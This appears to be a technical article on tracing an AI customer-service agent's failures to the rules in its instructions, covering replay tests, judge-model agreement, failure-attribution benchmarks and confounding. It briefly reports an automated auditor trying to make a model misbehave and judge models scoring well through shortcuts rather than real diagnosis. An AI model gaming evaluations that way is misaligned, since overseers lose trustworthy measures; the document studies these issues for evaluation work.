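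Evidence is mixed on whether an agent can predict its own behavior better than another model can. Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely a change to the prompt was to alter their answers, then had them make the same estimates for another model. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, but in another pairing, Qwen and GPT-OSS each did better on their own behavior. An operator therefore has little reason to prefer the agent's own account to that of a stronger model.

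The researchers also tested self-reports in practice by giving a model's account of its own weak points to an automated auditor that was trying to make the model misbehave. The reports seemed to help the auditor with some models, but the effects were small and mostly within the margin of error. Zeng and colleagues recommend checking a self-report against the model's behavior before acting on it, since an unreliable report can be worse than none.

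### Do judge models agree on what a rule means?

Judge models also help determine which decisions a rule covered, and two of them can disagree. Clifford and colleagues had six models apply 60 principles, such as a preference for "more specific and professional language", to pairs of replies. For each pair, a model labeled whether the principle applied and, if so, which reply the principle favored.

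| Agreement on | Two different models | One model, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the principle applies | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Which reply it favors | 72.2% | 80.5% |

The second row includes only cases where both models thought the principle applied. Since there are two replies to choose from, guessing would give 50%.

The 82.8% agreement in the first row is only modestly better than chance. On average, the principles in the study's lists applied to between 7% and 26% of the training pairs, depending on the model and dataset. If two models each picked 15% of the pairs at random, they would agree 74.5% of the time, mostly on pairs that neither picked.

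Suppose two judge models each mark 10,000 of the month's 100,000 decisions in the delivery agent's log as covered by the de-escalation rule. If they agree on 82.8% of all decisions, they have only 1,400 of those 10,000 in common, so the two denominators consist largely of different conversations. Judges would probably agree more often on this rule, because an angry customer is easier to recognize than professional language. But even at 95% agreement, each judge would count 2,500 exposures that the other didn't.

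Random mistakes of this kind make the rules' flag rates look more alike. If half the decisions that a judge assigned to the de-escalation rule belonged elsewhere, the rule's measured flag rate would be about 1.7% instead of 3.0%. A harmful rule would look less harmful, and a safe rule would look more harmful because some of other rules' failures would be counted as its own.

Other mistakes push the rate up. A judge that sees the whole conversation may be more likely to call a customer angry if the customer later complained. The rule's exposures would then contain too many flagged decisions. The operator can prevent this by hiding everything after the decision when it asks the judge which rules applied.

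One model disagreed with itself on the favored reply 19.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for two different models. An operator that labeled the same month twice could therefore get two different sets of rates. Asking the judge several times and taking the most common answer would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't correct a judge that consistently misreads a rule.

Filtering and rewording the principles didn't help much. Clifford and colleagues removed weak principles and had a model reword others using cases where they had failed. Agreement on the favored reply rose only to 73.0%, and agreement on whether the principle applied fell to 80.9%. The choice of judge mattered more. With the original principles, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on the favored reply 79.9% of the time, while pairs that included the small GPT-5.4-nano agreed 65% to 67%. All six models are well behind today's best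 models, so newer judges may agree more often.

A judge's overall verdict is also a poor guide to its verdicts on individual rules. Clifford and colleagues gave a model a whole list of principles and asked which reply was better. With the original principles, its choice matched a simple majority vote among the verdicts on the individual principles only 73.4% of the time. A model that sees the whole list can give some principles more weight than others and can apply preferences that aren't on the list. If such a judge marks a refund as wrong and cites the small-refund rule, the verdict may come from a preference the company never wrote down.

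### Finding a planted fault

Models do better when someone has planted the fault. In the *Prompt Codebooks* test, a model that had to locate one planted fault reached a macro F1 of 0.84 over 150 traces (records of an agent's steps). The F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the faults of a given type and rarely names that type wrongly. Macro F1 averages the scores for all types, counting rare types as much as common ones. A score of 0.84 is high enough to make asking a model worthwhile.

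Real failures are harder to trace than planted ones. With a planted fault, the experimenter knows that exactly one thing in the instructions is wrong. The delivery agent's failures can come from a broken upload tool, or from two rules that are each sensible alone but cause failures together. If a rule is at fault in only half of the failures, a model that always names a rule will be wrong at least half the time. The question should therefore offer "no rule" as an answer, and the company should check how often the model chooses it for known tool faults.

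Planted faults also tend to be visible in the text. Almost any reader would notice an instruction to refund the wrong customer. The small-refund rule, however, looks reasonable, and it is expensive only because some customers learn to use it every week. A model that sees one conversation at a time cannot detect this pattern.

The company can still use the answers to decide which rules to test. If it removed each of its 50 rules in turn and replayed a failed decision ten times for each, it would need 500 runs. If a model first names three likely rules, the company needs only 30 runs, but those 30 runs will miss the cause if it isn't one of the three.

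## How is a single failure traced to its cause?

A model that reads a failed conversation may narrow 50 rules to three possible causes, but the company still has to test them. Suppose a customer tells the delivery agent that a leaking container of soup scalded their hand. The agent apologizes, refunds €4 for the soup and closes the conversation, and nobody follows up on the injury.

The company first confirms that the case was a failure. Its standard for bad outcomes includes injuries that were not followed up, so the case counts even if the customer was happy with the refund.

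A reviewer then looks for the first wrong decision. The agent looked up the order, paid the refund and said goodbye. Its first mistake was paying the refund when it should have passed the case to a human. The goodbye was a normal reply once the agent had treated the case as a refund, though it seems careless.

Next, the reviewer lists possible causes of that decision. The hand-over tool may have been unavailable, which the reviewer can check in the saved record. The injury hand-over rule may not mention burns. The small-refund rule may have led the agent to pay instead of handing over. The de-escalation rule may also have contributed, since the customer was angry.

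If the tool was working, the company replays the payment decision from the saved input, changing one thing at a time. It might find this:

| Change to the input | Replays without a hand-over |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| De-escalation rule removed | 15 of 20 |
| Small-refund rule removed | 3 of 20 |
| "Including burns" added to the hand-over rule | 2 of 20 |

The de-escalation rule made little or no difference. Each of the other two changes prevents most of the failures, so the failure has several causes. The company would probably add the new wording, because removing the small-refund rule would affect thousands of other decisions a month.

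If no change made a clear difference, the company should record the cause as unknown, because a guess would count the failure against a rule that may not have caused it.

### How many replays are enough?

In the table's first row, the agent handed the case over in four of 20 replays even though nothing had changed. If the company had replayed each version only once, a useless change would have had a 20% chance of appearing to fix the failure. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which is about training agents that write software, similarly warns that one pair of random continuations doesn't establish what a single action caused.

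Five replays of each version are also often too few. If the agent fails four times out of five with a rule and once out of five without it, a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2. Twenty replays each are enough to detect a large effect like the one in the table, but not to distinguish 16 failures from 15.

Replaying only the suspect decision takes less compute than rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that holds everything before one decision fixed, edits only what the model sees at that point, and compares several samples from the original and edited inputs. It doesn't rerun the rest of the task, because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. The system tests ways of managing an agent's working context, but an operator could use the same method to test the effect of deleting a rule. The comparison would show whether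 the decision changes, but to learn whether the customer ends up better off, the operator would have to continue the conversation, usually with a simulated customer.

### When the but-for test fails

Removing a rule and checking whether the failure disappears is a form of the but-for test used in law, where something counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test can miss the cause when either of two rules alone would have led to the error.

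Suppose a customer claims €4 for a drink missing from a late order. The drink was in the bag, and this is the account's twentieth small claim this month. The small-refund rule tells the agent to pay. The company also has a late-order rule, under which the agent refunds any item a customer complains about if the order was over an hour late. The replays show:

| Rules in the input | What the agent does |
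|---|---|
| Both | Pays |
| Late-order rule only | Pays |
| Small-refund rule only | Pays |
| Neither | Checks the account's earlier claims and refuses |

The agent still pays when either rule is removed alone, so neither rule appears to be the cause. A reviewer who stopped there might blame the model and train it to refuse, even though it was following its instructions. Only the last row shows that the two rules together are responsible.

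The test can also assign too much blame. If a failure happens only when two rules are both present, removing either one prevents it. Each rule then looks fully responsible, so the blame adds up to 200%.

Testing rules in pairs would reveal both patterns, but 50 rules form 1,225 pairs, and replaying each pair ten times would take 12,250 runs. With three suspected rules, there are only three pairs to test. Shapley values can divide the blame among more rules, but this takes many more replays.

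### How Keeta traces failures in live service

Keeta runs a procedure of this kind around the clock on real conversations, as part of a system that Jiang and colleagues call CARE. The system looks for failures by the company's customer-service model, assigns each to a cause, and trains the model on the failures that the model itself caused. A frontier model from outside the company does the screening, analysis and review, so the customer-service model never evaluates its own output.

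The review starts from a fixed copy of each conversation, along with the tool results, the state of the order and the procedures that applied. The judge doesn't see which model handled the conversation, which experiment it belonged to, or what quality label it received earlier. If ξ is the evidence and μ the hidden information, every judgment *h* has to satisfy

*h(ξ, μ) = h(ξ, μ′)*

for any other value μ′. In other words, changing the hidden labels must not change the verdict. A judge that knew another system had already failed the conversation might simply repeat that result.

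A first pass gives each conversation a suspicion score. Low satisfaction, a long conversation or repeated requests for a human can raise the score, but they don't make a conversation a strong case on their own. Full analysis takes a lot of work, so the system selects a limited number of conversations from three groups: those with the strongest evidence of a failure, those near the cut-off, and some with low scores or from rare situations. Without the third group, the system would tend to find only kinds of failure that are already known.

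An independent reviewer then challenges the analysis and decides whether the agent's behavior was bad, expected or impossible to judge. The confirmed-bad rate is the number of confirmed failures divided by all conversations in the original set. For example, if the system fully analyzes 500 of 10,000 conversations and the reviewer confirms 60 failures, the confirmed-bad rate is 0.6%. If all 60 are real failures, the true rate is at least 0.6% but could be much higher, because the system didn't fully analyze the other 9,500 conversations.

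The figure is a lower bound only if the confirmations are correct. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well the verdicts match human reviewers' judgments across the service's languages.

### Five causes and five repairs

Each confirmed failure then goes to attribution, which sorts causes into five categories:

| Cause | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The error comes back with the same input and working tools | Train the model |
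| Procedure or prompt | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Revise the text |
| Tool, surrounding software or routing | A request has the wrong format or goes to the wrong place | Fix the software |
| Judge | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Recalibrate the judge and discard the label |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Restore the service and record no quality label |

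Where possible, the system replays the failure, changing the model, the written instructions and the tools one at a time. A procedure that changed shortly before a failure may have caused it, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. If the replays can't isolate one cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause" or "unknown".

If the first error was in a tool, the case goes to the people who repair the tool, even if the model made mistakes later. The model based those later decisions on false information, so training on them could teach it to work around a broken tool.

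If the model made the first error, another model writes a correction for that one decision, and a separate verifier checks it. Like the diagnosis, the correction follows the procedure in force at the time of the decision and uses only what was known then. Suppose the order system returned only "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The correction can remove this unsupported claim, but it can't give the order's real status if the agent learned that only later.

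Jiang and colleagues reject training on customer satisfaction, though it would avoid all this work. Most customers never leave a rating, and those who do rate the conversation only at the end. The score also depends on late couriers, the refund policy and the food itself, none of which the agent controls. Nobody can collect a rating for a replayed or simulated decision. The company still uses satisfaction to compare a new model with the old one in live service.

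### What CARE's results can show

Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4, the model that had been running its customer service. Jiang and colleagues tested each version of their own model on the same 559 simulated conversations, and compared its live satisfaction ratings with GPT-5.4's over the same period:

| Version | Confirmed-bad rate in simulation | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
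| Before the first round | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| After round 1 | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| After round 2 | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| After round 3 | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| After round 4 | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| After round 5 | 1.97% | +1.7 points |

GPT-5.4's confirmed-bad rate was 4.60%. Almost all of the improvement came in the first and last rounds. The final version had eleven bad cases, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.4, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. In live service, the last two differences in satisfaction were too small to distinguish from zero, so the new model roughly matched the old one.

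The final score may slightly overstate performance because the researchers used the same test to choose which variant to deploy. They trained four variants on the same corrections, with confirmed-bad rates between 1.79% and 2.87%, and deployed the one with the best combined score. All four had a lower confirmed-bad rate than the version after round 4, but they also passed fewer of the simulated cases, and two had a lower combined score.

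These results don't show how much attribution contributed, because the model, its training data and the surrounding software all changed over the five rounds. GPT-5.4 also received the software changes, which makes the live comparison within each period fairer but doesn't show which part of the process helped. The researchers compared different ways of learning from the corrections, but they didn't compare CARE with a system that skips attribution and trains on every confirmed failure, including those caused by tools or procedures.

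Relying on an external judge is another limitation, because the same inspection procedure finds the failures used for training and later grades the trained model. If the judge misses some kind of error, training doesn't correct it and the test doesn't count it, so the confirmed-bad rate could fall while those errors continue.

Jiang and colleagues don't report what share of failures each cause accounted for or how accurate the attribution step was. We therefore can't tell whether faulty procedures caused 5% or 50% of Keeta's failures, or how often the system attributed failures to the wrong part. The researchers acknowledge that attribution relies on a model's judgment and that attribution errors carry over into training.

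### Finding the decision that committed the agent

Keeta's system finds the first wrong decision mainly by reading the record. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the responsible decision by experiment. The software restores a failed run to just before one step, has the same model decide again from the same input, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original failure. If a new decision at that step often avoids the failure, the step may be responsible.

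There is a complication, because continuing the run also redraws every later decision. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides whether to pay a refund, and writes a confirmation. It wrongly decides to pay in 60% of attempts, and the failed run is one of those. Redrawing each step would give:

| Step redrawn | Bad outcomes | Change from the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 60% | −40 points |
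| Decision to pay | 60% | −40 points |
| Confirmation | 100% | 0 points |

The look-up did not contribute to the error, but it appears to matter as much as the decision to pay because restarting from the look-up also makes the agent decide again whether to pay.

Shah's point-of-commitment rule solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is the decision to pay, after which another attempt no longer prevents the failure. But with too few replays, the interval for the true step might include zero, and the rule could then pick an earlier step that didn't cause the failure.

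Shah tested the method on small artificial models of an agent with planted causes. In a three-step model, it correctly found that the middle step was the cause. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Testing each step separately produced blame scores that added up to more than the whole failure, while Shapley values split the blame almost equally, at 0.44 and 0.45. These tests show that the calculation can work when its assumptions hold, but not how accurate it is on a real agent with dozens of steps.

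Replay also needs a safe copy of the agent's tools, because replaying a refund decision 20 times with the real ones could issue 20 refunds. Shah used simulated tools and left tools with real side effects out of scope. Models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so the software reports how often a replay reproduces the original action.

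Redrawing a decision won't reveal a rule that causes the same mistake every time. If the small-refund rule always makes the agent pay, every new attempt ends in a payment, and no step appears to have any effect. The company has to change the input instead. Shah's software can also edit the context, force a particular action, replace a tool's result or switch to another model.

### How well can models find the failing step?

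A model could also find the failing step by reading the log, which would avoid most of these replays. The standard starting point is the Who&When benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), built from 184 failures of systems in which several AI agents work together. The paper defines a decisive error as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and counts the earliest if there are several. The three experts who labeled the logs applied this but-for test by reading, without replaying the runs.

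The labeling was difficult. It took the three experts 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The best model results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. The step figure is an average over short and long logs, on which random guessing would score 11.6%.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on parts of the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of the short logs (about 33 of 63), which averaged nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long logs, finding the step in 39.3% (about 11 of 28). With so few long logs, a single one changes that result by almost four points.

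Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be traced reliably because its logs contain only what the agents wrote. They collected 220 new failures with the agents' full inputs. A tool-using model found the right step in 30.3% of these, but in only 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the score from 30.3% to 33.3%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher, but the large benefit of full inputs is another reason to save them.

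The two benchmarks can also give different answers for the same failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent assigned to check facts lets it through. Zhang and colleagues count the first agent's error as decisive if correcting it would have led to success. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until that point. Either answer could be useful, but a company that mixes the two definitions would have failure counts that mean different things.

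### High scores that don't require a diagnosis

A model can score well on some of these tests without analyzing the failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the failures they examined. A tracing method that scores 80% may therefore be no better than this rule, which ignores the log.

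Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to search 596 failures of agents serving simulated airline and retail customers for an action after which the correct result was no longer reachable. They found one in only 66 cases (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing, while success was still possible. The convention in such cases is to label the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. A company that asks for one decisive step in every case will often get an answer that depends on this convention.

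Planted errors create another shortcut. The benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The new failure is good evidence that the inserted error mattered. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in two of the benchmark's systems, a simple classifier could identify the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time from the words in each step's reasoning. The classifier never compared steps with each other, so it couldn't have checked whether the reasoning was wrong.

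Xu and Gao also fine-tuned judge models on one system's labels. The judges scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added harmless reasoning after the error. They had learned to locate the error by where the agent's written reasoning stopped. Of 55 natural failures from another benchmark, a similar word-based classifier found 20%, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 54.5%. The 54.5% figure is a better guide to real use than the near-perfect scores on planted errors.

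Long logs make failures harder to trace. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens, or roughly two to three novels. Repeatedly asking Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it hadn't yet read raised its F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608, while asking it only to reconsider its answer raised the score to 0.479. On short logs, where the model had already read most of the evidence, extra rounds often made it switch to a wrong answer. The delivery agent's conversations are short, so repeated questioning would probably help little.

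### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a diagnosis leads to a repair, which avoids the problem of doubtful labels. Its 62 failures come from small models doing refund, recall and stock-keeping tasks for a simulated online shop. Another model reads the full log of a failure and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times with the new action and five times with the agent's original action as a control. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

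The control prevents models from getting credit for luck. Runs restarted from random steps without any changes succeeded 27.7% of the time. Of 13 models, Grok 4.7 scored highest, improving on its controls by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Every model failed on the same five cases.

A failure may have no single right step to change. In one case, the agent paid the correct refunds for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five runs, compared with one of five in the control. Two others told the agent to look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five runs, compared with none in the control. Another changed a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five runs, compared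 with two of five in the control.

Repairing either the email or the earlier look-up could have fixed the run, so a test that accepted only one step would have marked a working diagnosis as wrong. For the same reason, a successful repair doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original cause. The choice of step also varies between attempts. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

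### From the failing step to the rule

Depending on which of these benchmarks is used, the correct answer is an agent, a step, a type of error or a broad component such as the model or its surrounding software, but never the written rule that caused the failure. In the scalded customer's case, a perfect answer would be "the decision to pay €4". That decision's input included the small-refund rule, the hand-over rule and dozens of others, and the step number doesn't show which of them mattered.

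Replacing the action doesn't show this either. If the company forces the agent to call a human instead of paying, the customer gets help, and the replay counts as a success. But the rules haven't changed, so the agent may make the same payment when the next customer reports a burn. To find the rule, the company has to change the instructions and let the agent choose what to do.

Knowing the step still saves a lot of work. Otherwise, the company would have to repeat the 500 replays for its 50 rules at every decision, or 4,000 replays in a conversation with eight decisions.

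Step-finding is least useful when the agent correctly follows a bad rule. In *ReplayRCA*, the shop's written policies determine the correct refund, so an agent that obeys a harmful policy passes the test and leaves no failure to trace. Keeta's reviewer had the same difficulty with the refund inquiry that ended at a list of orders. The standard for bad outcomes therefore has to come from outside the rules.

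A correct trace also covers only one case. The replays can show that the small-refund rule helped cause the missed injury, but not how many other customers got a fair refund quickly because of the same rule.

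## Why does a high rate not show that a rule is at fault?

A trace covers one failure, while the delivery agent's monthly log covers all 100,000 decisions. In that log, the de-escalation rule's flag rate of 3.0% is nine times the 0.33% for all other decisions. But the agent uses this rule mainly with angry customers. Suppose a reviewer reads each conversation up to the moment of the decision and labels the customer as angry or calm:

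| | With the de-escalation rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Angry customers | 298 of 9,000 (3.3%) | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) |
| Calm customers | 2 of 1,000 (0.20%) | 180 of 87,000 (0.21%) |
| All customers | 300 of 10,000 (3.0%) | 300 of 90,000 (0.33%) |

Among angry customers and among calm ones, decisions made with the rule are flagged slightly less often than those made without it, yet they are flagged far more often overall. Without the rule, angry customers complain roughly 19 times as often as calm ones. Angry customers account for 90% of the decisions made with the rule and only 3% of those made without it, so the bottom row mostly compares angry customers with calm ones.

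In medicine, this is called confounding by indication. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so patients on those drugs die at a higher rate, even if the drugs help. The reversal in the table is an example of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* defines as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups.

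The separate rows are the fairer comparison here because the anger came before the decision. The anger made the agent more likely to apply the rule and the customer more likely to complain.

### What if the agent always used the rule?

Standardization combines the rows into one figure without letting the mix of customers distort it. The analyst takes the flag rate in each group and weights it by that group's share of all traffic, which is 12% for angry customers and 88% for calm ones:

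*rule always applied: 0.12 × 3.31% + 0.88 × 0.20% = 0.57%*

*rule never applied: 0.12 × 4.00% + 0.88 × 0.21% = 0.66%*

Over 100,000 decisions, that is about 573 flags with the rule and 662 without it. But the first figure is fragile because 88% of its weight falls on a group of 1,000 calm customers who sent only two flags in total. One more flag from that group would raise the figure to about 660 and remove almost all of the difference.

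The company has little reason to use the rule on every calm customer, so it would probably rather know what would have happened without it in the 10,000 decisions where the agent did apply it. At the rates without the rule, the 9,000 angry customers would have sent 360 flags and the 1,000 calm ones about two, for a total of 362, compared with the actual 300. The 95% interval for the difference runs from nine flags caused by the rule to 133 prevented. The log is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit or no effect, and it gives no support to the idea that the rule multiplies complaints by nine.

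### What the estimate assumes

This reading depends on several assumptions, which *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2020) sets out for medical studies. Each group has to contain decisions with and without the rule (positivity). If the agent had applied the rule to every angry customer, there would be no 4.0% to compare with. "With the rule" also has to mean the same thing throughout (consistency), so changing the rule's wording mid-month would be a problem.

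The hardest assumption to defend is exchangeability, which requires that, within each group, the decisions with and without the rule be alike in everything else that affects complaints. The company should ask why the agent didn't apply the rule to 3,000 angry customers. Perhaps many of them had never received their order, and the agent went straight to the refund. Suppose such customers send flags 8% of the time and other angry customers 3% of the time, with or without the rule. If customers with missing orders made up 20% of the angry customers without the rule and 6% of those with it, the flag rates would be 4.0% and 3.3%. The rule would then appear to reduce flags only because fewer of the customers it was applied to had missing orders.

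*Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias* (2025) presents statistical methods for detecting and measuring this problem in data on software projects. A calculation like the one above at least shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the high rate, and here a fairly ordinary one would be enough. Only assigning the rule at random would make the groups alike in ways nobody recorded.

The comparison also uses flags, so it can't distinguish an apology that solved the problem from one that only made customers less likely to report it.

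### When anger is measured badly

An imperfect label for anger doesn't always cause bias. Nab and colleagues point out that if the recorded value determined the treatment, adjusting for that value is enough, even when it is wrong. Suppose software labels each customer, and the agent applies the rule whenever the label is "angry", apart from some random exceptions. The analyst can then adjust for the same label. Mislabeled customers don't bias the comparison because the agent applied the rule based on their label rather than their true mood.

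It is different if the agent reads the customer's mood for itself and the analyst relies on a judge model's label. Suppose the judge recognizes 80% of angry customers and wrongly labels 5% of calm ones as angry, with equal accuracy whether or not the agent applied the rule or the customer complained. The table would then look like this:

| Judge's label | Flag rate with the rule | Flag rate without it |
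|---|---|---|
| Angry | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Calm | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The rule now looks harmful in both groups. Most of the 6,750 decisions labeled "angry" without the rule involve calm customers, which lowers the flag rate for that group. Of the 2,750 decisions labeled "calm" with the rule, 1,800 involve angry customers, which raises the flag rate for that group. After standardization, the flag rates are 2.4% with the rule and 0.4% without it, so the adjustment removes only about a quarter of the distortion. Even with a judge that recognized 95% of angry customers and mislabeled only 1% of calm ones, the standardized rates would be 1.4% with the rule and 0.6% without it.

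Epidemiologists long assumed that adjusting for a badly measured yes-or-no confounder gives an answer between the unadjusted figure and the truth. Ogburn and VanderWeele proved this for measurement errors unrelated to treatment or outcome, provided the treatment doesn't help one group and harm the other. They also gave an example where that condition fails and the adjusted answer falls outside that range.

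Rules can have opposite effects in different situations. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, measured how written lessons affected agents' success and found that many helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so their average effect was small. In one case, a lesson about checking music playback on Spotify distracted an agent shopping for a coffee grinder. Each estimate of a lesson's effect on a task comes from only twelve runs, so some of these reversals are probably noise. Still, the delivery company should look at the rates for each group before combining them, since a rule that calms angry customers might irritate calm ones.

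### A reversal among coding agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, found a real case in 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five AI coding agents. Projects accepted 53.8% of the requests that listed a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of those that didn't, so human help seemed to make the work worse.

But OpenAI's Codex submitted 65% of all requests. Its acceptance rate was high, and it listed a co-author on only 1.2% of its requests. For four of the five agents, co-authored requests were accepted more often than requests without a co-author. The difference was 41.2 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot, 33.5 for Devin, and much smaller for the other two.

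This second answer was misleading too. When the researchers compared requests to the same project, Devin's difference shrank to 1.6 points. More than half of Copilot's requests without a co-author were marked as unfinished drafts, which projects would rarely accept. Among requests with more than one commit (a saved step of work), Copilot's difference within projects was 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. But only 38 of those requests had no co-author, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect of less than about 22 points.

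Different agents also do different work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 82% for documentation changes and 66% for bug fixes, so an agent that mostly writes documentation can look better than one that mostly fixes bugs.

The delivery company should expect the same difficulty. Dividing its customers by anger reverses the first result, but dividing them further by language, order value or type of complaint could change the result again.

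### Statistical debugging

Software engineers have a similar problem when a program crashes and thousands of conditions were true at the time. In 2005, Liblit, Naik and colleagues, in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, described a way to rank the suspects. They add small checks to a program, such as whether a number is negative. Each run then reports which conditions were true and whether the run failed. To keep the program fast, it makes only a random sample of the checks. Each condition gets three scores:

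*Failure = failed runs in which the condition was true ÷ all runs in which it was true*

*Context = failed runs in which the program checked the condition ÷ all runs in which it checked the condition*

*Increase = Failure − Context*

Suppose a program looks for a file, finds nothing, sets a counter to zero and then crashes when it tries to open the file. Every run in which the counter is zero at that point fails, so the condition "the counter is zero" has a Failure score of 100%. But every run that reaches this check will crash anyway, so the Context score is also 100% and the Increase is zero. The condition "the file is missing" has a high Increase because most runs that reach that earlier check find the file and finish normally.

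For the delivery agent, the condition is that the agent applied the de-escalation rule, and a flag counts as a failure. The result depends on which decisions the analyst uses as the context:

| Context | Failure | Context score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 3.00% | 0.60% | +2.40 points |
| Decisions with angry customers | 3.31% | 3.48% | −0.17 points |

The second context score is the flag rate among all 12,000 angry customers, 418 of whom sent a flag. In a program, each check sits on a particular line, so the program's structure supplies the context automatically. With an AI agent, someone has to work out that anger is the relevant context and record it.

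The Increase is also smaller than the rule's effect. The difference between angry customers with and without the rule is −0.69 points, but the Increase is only a quarter of that, −0.17 points, because three-quarters of the decisions in the context score used the rule. If the agent applied a rule to 99% of angry customers, the Increase would be only a hundredth of the rule's effect. The Increase can help the company find suspect rules, but the company should measure the harm by the difference between decisions with and without the rule.

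### How well statistical debugging works

Liblit and colleagues designed the method to use reports from many users' machines, but tested it by running five programs on about 32,000 random inputs each. They kept a condition only if the 95% interval for its Increase was entirely above zero. For Rhythmbox, a music player, this left 537 of 857,384 conditions.

Many of the remaining conditions pointed to the same bug, so the researchers ranked them by a combination of Increase and the number of failures. They then took the top condition, discarded every run in which it was true, and ranked the other conditions again. This cut Rhythmbox's list to 15 conditions, which helped them find two bugs after several hours of work on each. In an image-processing program, they found three previously unknown bugs in less than 20 minutes each.

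They also planted nine bugs in a program that detects plagiarism. Seven of them caused failures, and the first eight conditions on the final list covered all seven. Across the programs, identifying a bug took between 10 and 40 failed runs in which the right condition was true. The injury hand-over rule gets four flags a month, so it would take at least two and a half months to reach 10.

A high score doesn't prove that a condition caused the failure. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021) note that most techniques of this kind measure correlation and are subject to confounding. In *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020) describe a database tool that sometimes crashed. Statistical debugging identified 14 suspicious conditions, but only three were causally connected to the crash. Their method reruns the program while forcing suspicious conditions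 back to normal, much as an operator replays a decision without a rule. It found the root cause in all six applications they tested.

*Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) tested statistical rankings on 457 bugs in C programs. The top-ranked location was correct for 33% of the faults. The best approach was to check at most the top five locations, then work backwards from the wrong output through only the code that had affected it. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapted the rankings to teams of AI agents. The system reruns a failed task several times and looks for actions that keep recurring when it fails. It identified the correct action in 29% of the failures in the Who&When benchmark, less than the newest models achieve on parts of the benchmark by reading the logs.

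A negative Increase doesn't show that a rule is harmless either. Liblit and colleagues warn that a condition can cause one bug and still score below zero if other bugs are more common when the condition is absent. The de-escalation rule may well have caused most of its 60 complaints about canned apologies while preventing a larger number of complaints about rudeness. If so, the company could keep the rule and rewrite the apology.

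### Looking only at flagged decisions

A busy review team may read only the decisions that users flagged, which can create a pattern that doesn't exist in the full log. Suppose the courier is late for 1,000 of 10,000 orders, and the agent applies the late-order rule to exactly those. The agent makes a mistake in 10% of conversations, whether or not the order is late. Every customer with a late order or an agent mistake complains, and nobody else does.

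| | Late-order rule applied | Not applied |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among all decisions | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) |
| Mistakes among flagged decisions | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 900 of 900 (100%) |

The rule has no effect, but it seems to prevent nine out of ten mistakes if you look only at the flags. A customer whose order arrived on time had no other reason to complain, so every flag from that group involves a mistake. Statisticians call this collider bias. Collecting more flags wouldn't remove the bias, but using a random sample of all decisions would.

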